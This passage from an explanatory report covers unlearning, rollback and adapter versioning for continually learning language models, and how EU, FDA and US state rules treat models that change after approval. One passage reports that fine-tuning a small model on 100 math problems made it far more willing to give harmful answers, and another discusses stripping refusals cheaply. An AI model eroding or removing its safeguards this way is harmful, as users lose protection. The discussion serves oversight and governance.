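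Undoing an update can take much less computation, because the operator has to repeat only the training after the bad data arrived. On Geyko and colleagues' iPhone, removing an example from a month ago would mean repeating 30 daily updates of about 1.2 kilojoules each, which would use about two-thirds of the battery's rated charge. This is practical overnight with the phone plugged in, if iOS lets the app keep running. But the phone must have kept the old checkpoint, a month of training data, and a record of the order in which it used the data.

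Operators can reduce the retraining needed to delete data by dividing the data in advance. SISA training, an early example cited in *Unlearning in LLMs*, splits the training data into shards so that a deletion requires retraining only on the affected part. Separate adapters for different customers can confine updates in the same way. However, each model or adapter then learns from less data.

Live reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because users reacted to answers from the model with the bad update, and a corrected model would have given different answers. The operator can omit the bad examples but can't find out how users would have reacted to the corrected model's answers. Exact removal may require discarding all the feedback collected after the bad update.

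### Approximate unlearning

Most unlearning methods for language models try to get a similar result without retraining. A request to unlearn may cover particular passages, such as private messages, or everything the model has learned about a person or organisation. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both kinds and reports that work on the second kind is growing.

A basic method reverses training on the data to be forgotten while continuing to train on other data:

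$$L(\theta)=-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Minimising the first term makes the unwanted text less probable. The second term protects other abilities but, like replay, only those its examples cover. $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Minimising the first term aggressively can damage related knowledge, while minimising it only slightly may leave the text recoverable.

This trade-off appears when developers try to remove outdated programming knowledge. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests existing unlearning methods on functions that software libraries have withdrawn or replaced, and finds clear trade-offs between forgetting the old functions and preserving the model's abilities. This case is difficult because an old function and its replacement often have similar names and uses, but it is common for coding assistants that need regular updates.

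It is also difficult to show that the data are gone. A model that no longer repeats a message when asked directly may still repeat it when the prompt is reworded. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning paper, cites two papers whose titles point to further problems. According to these titles, unlearning isn't deletion, and it can undergo "catastrophic failure" under quantization.

Quantization could undo unlearning. Suppose an operator removes a fact by moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.33, and then stores the model in 4 bits. Rounding returns the weight to 0.30. If the same happens throughout the network, the fact may come back. The operator should therefore test unlearning on the exact quantized version that users will run, and test it again after later updates.

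Research on exact deletion continues, including *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which addresses models with billions of weights. For now, approximate unlearning is a reasonable way to make a model less likely to produce unwanted text, but it gives an operator little basis for promising that data have been deleted. For recent updates, retraining from a checkpoint is better if the operator has kept everything the retraining requires.

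### Devices with different versions

A provider can restore an earlier version for everyone who uses its servers, but a manufacturer can't restore one on devices that are offline. Suppose 10 million phones install a faulty update and 2% of them then stay offline for a week. Even if the manufacturer withdraws the update on the first day, 200,000 phones will still be running it at the end of the week.

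Each phone should therefore be able to roll back without a connection. If it keeps the release and stores updates as adapters, its owner can switch off a bad update immediately. The manufacturer could also make a shared update expire unless the phone regularly confirms that it is still approved. Expiry would limit how long a withdrawn update stays in use, but would also take good updates away from people who are offline for a long time.

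When a phone comes back online, its adapter may work badly if the manufacturer has replaced the base model, because an adapter is a correction to a particular set of weights. *ReLoRA* (2026) calls compatibility between existing adapters and updated models a critical challenge, and notes that retraining every adapter is expensive and delays the release of a new version. An earlier method, PortLLM, applies the old adapter to the new model unchanged. This takes little computation but may miss interactions between the adapter and the changes to the base model. *ReLoRA* starts from both the old adapter and the change in the base model, then trains further.

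*ReLoRA* is designed for services that a provider maintains, not for a phone that has missed several versions. A phone that has kept its owner's training examples can train a new adapter on the new model, but this takes hours if the history is long. Until training finishes, the phone can use the new model without a personal adapter or keep running the old model. The phone also needs a matching adapter if the manufacturer rolls back the base model, so it should keep the previous version's adapter until the new version has proved reliable.

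Every adapter file should record which base model it belongs to, and the phone should refuse to load it on any other. This is especially important for in-cell updates, because consolidation changes both the codes and the scales that define the intervals. A fingerprint of the base model's file is enough for the check, but it must cover the scales as well as the codes, because Liu and colleagues point out that someone could change the scales, and therefore the model, without changing the codes.

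The manufacturer can learn from these records which versions are in use, but not how each personal model behaves. When an owner reports a fault, staff may be unable to reproduce it without the owner's adapter, which may contain private information. They can still ask the owner to switch the adapter off. If the fault disappears, the adapter probably contributed to it; otherwise, staff can look for the fault in the shared model.

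Keeping saved versions also conflicts with deleting data. Rolling back a bad update requires a checkpoint saved before it, but that checkpoint may still contain private text the model has since been asked to forget, and restoring it would bring the text back. Each saved version therefore needs a record of its training data, so that a deletion request can be applied to every version trained on the data in question. The deletion can't be applied on an offline phone until the phone reconnects.

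## How regulation treats a model that changes after approval

Product law usually requires a company to check a product before sale and holds that company responsible for it afterwards. Continual adaptation makes both steps harder. One approved model can become thousands of unchecked models, and the data that changes a model may come from its user instead of its maker. Regulators in Europe and the United States have mostly responded by asking companies to describe future changes in advance, or by making anyone who changes a model enough go through the process again.

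### Rules that attach to a version

Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that some laws decide which models to regulate by the amount of computing used to train them. That amount is a rough proxy for what a model can do at release. If a model gains abilities while in use, the proxy becomes less accurate, and there could eventually be at least as many different models as users. The results of an audit done before release also become outdated as the model changes.

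Some commentators would rather regulate AI companies than individual models. A regulator would examine how a company trains and tests its models, without deciding what counts as a new version. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could undermine this approach too, since important changes would happen after the model left the company. The objection is strong for a model that learns on its owner's phone, but much weaker for a company like Cursor, which runs every update itself.

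### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, education and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. This is a documented check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, but it can become so if a company uses it to rank job applicants.

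Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, and a customer who made the change becomes the provider.

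Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification does not affect. This helps less with a language model than with a machine, because an update to shared weights can affect almost anything the model does.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Other cases are less clear. The retailer might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. It might lower the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Each of these changes could alter the risks,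 but the Act has no numerical threshold for a substantial change. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines.

### Changes that a provider plans in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the change.

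Nobody can list in advance the weights a model will learn from its users. A provider could more realistically specify the training procedure, the kind of data and the limits within which performance must stay. Schnurr reads the allowance in roughly this way, so that learning from user interactions can fall within it only while the changes stay inside the limits set in the risk assessment. The provider therefore has to keep testing to know when the system has crossed a limit.

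Providers also have a reason to set those limits wide, since wider limits mean fewer new assessments. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. The only listed uses that currently require an outside assessor involve biometrics, such as face recognition. A recruitment company could therefore set wide limits for its own learning system, and no outsider would have to approve them before sale.

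Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain. The retailer's system could create one if it learned from hiring records, because people it had left off the shortlist would rarely appear in them as successful employees.

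Suppose the system shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates 2 percentage points apart, the documentation allows a gap of 5 points, and each retraining multiplies the gap by 1.3. The gap would grow to 2.6, 3.4, 4.4 and then 5.7 points, so the fourth retraining would exceed the limit even though each one looked routine. To detect this, the company has to measure outcomes by group after every update. For characteristics such as ethnicity, this can require sensitive personal data, which the Act allows companies to process for this purpose only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

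A change to one system can also make another perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update to the first program, made under an approved plan, could make it more accurate for elderly patients but shift its scores outside the range on which the second program's vendor tested its alarms. The alarms could then get worse even if neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

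It is also unclear whether testing an update on real users counts as releasing it. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for such tests. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, although their developers routinely try new versions on a small share of users. If regulators treated every such trial as a release, they would discourage one of the better ways of finding faults.

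### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these rules unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore avoid the new duties for years by leaving an old system's design unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

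It's unclear what this means for a system that learns. If "design" means the architecture and the learning procedure, the weights could change every day without a change of design. If it includes how the system behaves, ordinary learning could eventually bring the system under the rules. The Commission should rule out the first reading, because it would let a system become very different from the one originally sold without being assessed.

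### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission intends to enforce these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

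The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of pre-training to the end of its use, even when its provider updates it. The provider must keep the model's documentation current throughout. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously. Regulators therefore largely avoid having to decide whether an update creates a new version, because these duties apply either way.

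The Commission needed a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this has happened, the Commission uses computing:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold must document the modification, publish a summary of the data used for it and have a copyright policy covering those data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also take on the duties that apply to such models.

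The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. It expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. The rule doesn't specify whether successive updates are added together. A company that trains every few hours could pass the one-third threshold in total without any single update coming close.

### A phone update measured against the threshold

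For some dense language models, which use all their weights on every token, the Commission accepts the estimate

$$C\approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Geyko and colleagues' 405-record run on an iPhone used a model with 3 billion weights and 0.64 million tokens, counting all three passes, so

$$C\approx 6\times(3\times10^{9})\times(0.64\times10^{6})\approx 1.2\times10^{16}.$$

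This is somewhat too high, because training an adapter skips part of the work that the formula assumes. The Commission's estimate for an unnamed model of similar size, with 2.6 billion weights, can stand in for the original training compute. That estimate is $1.5\times10^{23}$ operations. The threshold is a third of that, $5\times10^{22}$, or about 4 million times as much as the phone used. A phone that trained on 10,000 new tokens every day, three times each, would take about 250,000 years to reach it.

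A harmful update can be even smaller. Springer and colleagues made Qwen3-1.7B much more willing to give harmful answers by training it on 100 school mathematics problems. The estimate of computing below assumes that each problem had 300 tokens and that training went through them ten times.

| Update | Computing used | One-third threshold | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone adapter, 405 records | $1.2\times10^{16}$ | $5\times10^{22}$ | 4 million times |
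| 100 mathematics problems, 1.7 billion weights | $3\times10^{15}$ | $1.2\times10^{23}$ | 40 million times |

The threshold in the second row uses the Commission's figure for another unnamed model, which also has 1.7 billion weights. The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The Commission could fairly reply that it designed the threshold to decide who must write documentation, and that nobody wants every phone owner to become a provider. An owner who keeps an adapter private isn't putting a model on the market anyway. The one-third figure is also only an indication. If a company used very little computing to strip the refusals from a powerful model and then sold the result, the Commission could still argue that systemic risk had changed significantly. But a company that damaged refusals by accident would have no reason to suspect such a change,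 because its update would fall far below the only number in the rule. A short test of refusals before and after the update would give a better warning than the threshold does.

### Change control plans for medical devices

American regulators have more experience approving changes in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company that needs to change a medical device already on sale generally has to file again with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2019 the agency proposed predetermined change control plans as an alternative for software that learns, and Congress authorised them in 2022.

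The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks companies to describe the planned modifications, explain how they will develop, validate and release them, and assess their impact. For each modification, the method has to cover data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the plan, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

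A hypothetical program might judge from a photograph whether a mole needs a biopsy. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on photographs from new clinics. The plan would specify who labels the photographs and require each new version to find at least 95% of the melanomas in a test set never used for training, with no loss of accuracy on darker skin. The impact assessment might cover the risk that training on photographs from one brand of camera makes the program worse with others. If a version found only 93% of the melanomas, the company could not release it under the plan.

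This is a good arrangement for a narrow program, because the company commits itself to a pass mark before seeing the results. Unlike a recruitment company assessing itself under the AI Act, it also has to persuade an outside reviewer that the pass mark is right. A language model that talks to patients is harder to cover, because the plan would need tests for wrong advice, missed emergencies and unsuitable refusals in conversations that could turn to almost any subject.

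A language model can get through FDA review, however. McGuireWoods, another law firm, reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes medication. The software carries out a clinician's treatment plan, and UpDoc describes it as the first such device to use language models that deal directly with patients. Clearance does not by itself allow a model to keep learning from patients, and it remains unclear whether any authorised plan covers that.

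Most companies haven't used these plans even for simpler AI. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity". Companies may find it hard to predict which changes they will want, or they may not intend to update their devices much. The low use is a reason to doubt that such plans would quickly become normal for language models, which change more often and less predictably.

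### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. As enacted, the law counts both the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning towards that total. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification counts as substantial.

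This lets each large developer choose its own test for which updates count, at least at first. A developer could reasonably choose a measured fall in refusals or a rise in dangerous abilities, but it could also choose a test that its frequent small updates would never meet. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also targets developers of the largest models. Neither law is likely to affect a hospital or phone owner who adapts a small open model, because a model like the one on Geyko and colleagues' phone starts hundreds of times below California's threshold.

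### Who is liable when control is shared

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability problem with an example involving three parties. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the product, which keeps learning, and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

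The agent's use of the model caused the harm, but the agent didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer understands the model best but had no part in the later changes. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with its own legal risks. At present, the people who understand a powerful model usually also control its abilities and safeguards, which makes the developer an obvious target for regulation. Continual learning could separate understanding from control by giving more control to users who know much less about the model.

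In this example, there is a good case for making the software company primarily liable. It can be expected to know insurance rules, it decided to sell a product that keeps learning, and it could regularly test pairs of applications that differ only in details associated with race. The case is weaker if the learning happens on the agent's own computer, where the company can't see the updated model. But the company could still have limited what the product could learn, or built the test into the software.

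Responsibility is easier to judge when a user deliberately trains a model to break the law, and Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding that user responsible in some way. He also asks what the developer owes for making the modification possible, and what happens when victims can't find the user or the user can't pay. A developer that never pays in such cases has little reason to make its safeguards hard to remove, but one that always pays may stop releasing models that others can adapt.

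### Drift limits, logs and separate components

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four responses to models that keep learning, and acknowledges that none is fully developed.

A drift limit would require a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from the version that regulators or testers examined. A regulator could set the limit on the KL divergence between that version's answers and the current version's. As with distillation, this covers only the kinds of prompt used, so some of them have to be dangerous requests. For small classifiers, certified regions of safe weights would give a stronger guarantee. The amount of computing is a poor measure of drift, as the phone example shows. Distance between weights isn't much better, because the models trained by in-cell learning lost general abilities while every weight stayed inside its rounding interval.

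Update logs would record what a model learned and when. In the insurance case, if the software company had kept 1,000 successive versions and the discrimination persisted once it appeared, staff could find the responsible update in about ten rounds by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. The log would show whether that update came from the company's retraining or from the agent's use. But a log detailed enough to explain the fault might have to contain clients' private information. The operator could keep the sensitive part on the agent's computer and store only a fingerprint of it centrally, which would make later tampering detectable without disclosing the text.

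The third proposal is to separate the parts of a system that learn from the parts that keep it safe. An adapter alone doesn't achieve this, because it changes the model's output even though the original weights stay frozen. A separate, fixed filter that checks requests and answers would do better, since updates to the main model couldn't change it. The filter would still miss harms its designers hadn't anticipated, and it would take up memory that a phone may not have.

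Continuing certification would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, possibly letting regulators see how a model behaves in real time. This option addresses the problem most directly, but it is also the most intrusive. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each person's model could raise serious privacy concerns. For personal models, a regulator could reasonably ask for the results of standard tests run on the device without collecting the owner's conversations.

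### The cost to small operators

Much of the cost of an assessment is the same however many people use the model. Suppose each assessment costs €20,000 and an operator updates monthly, for a total of €240,000 a year. That is €0.24 per user for an operator with a million users, but €480 per patient for a clinic with 500. The clinic would probably stop updating or go back to a large provider's standard model, and either choice could leave patients with a worse tool.

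Schnurr is also concerned that a low threshold for modifying a general-purpose system could make many ordinary users of AI providers in the legal sense. Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, are among the companies that supported the series in which his paper appeared, but the concern is still reasonable. The Omnibus similarly notes that most companies in the EU are small, and it lets small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management.

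Exempting small operators altogether would be a mistake, because the harm from a bad update depends on what people use the model for. A clinic's model can give a patient dangerous advice as easily as a hospital chain's can. Moving most of the work to suppliers would be better. A supplier could have its updating procedure assessed once, including the permitted data, the limits on performance and the tests, and then provide the tests with the model. A clinic that stayed within those limits would only have to run the tests and keep the results. If it went beyond them, it would need its own assessment.

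This extends the logic of the FDA's plans from one manufacturer to its customers. It would also require the supplier to accept some liability for updates it never sees, which suppliers will resist unless the tests can catch most failures.
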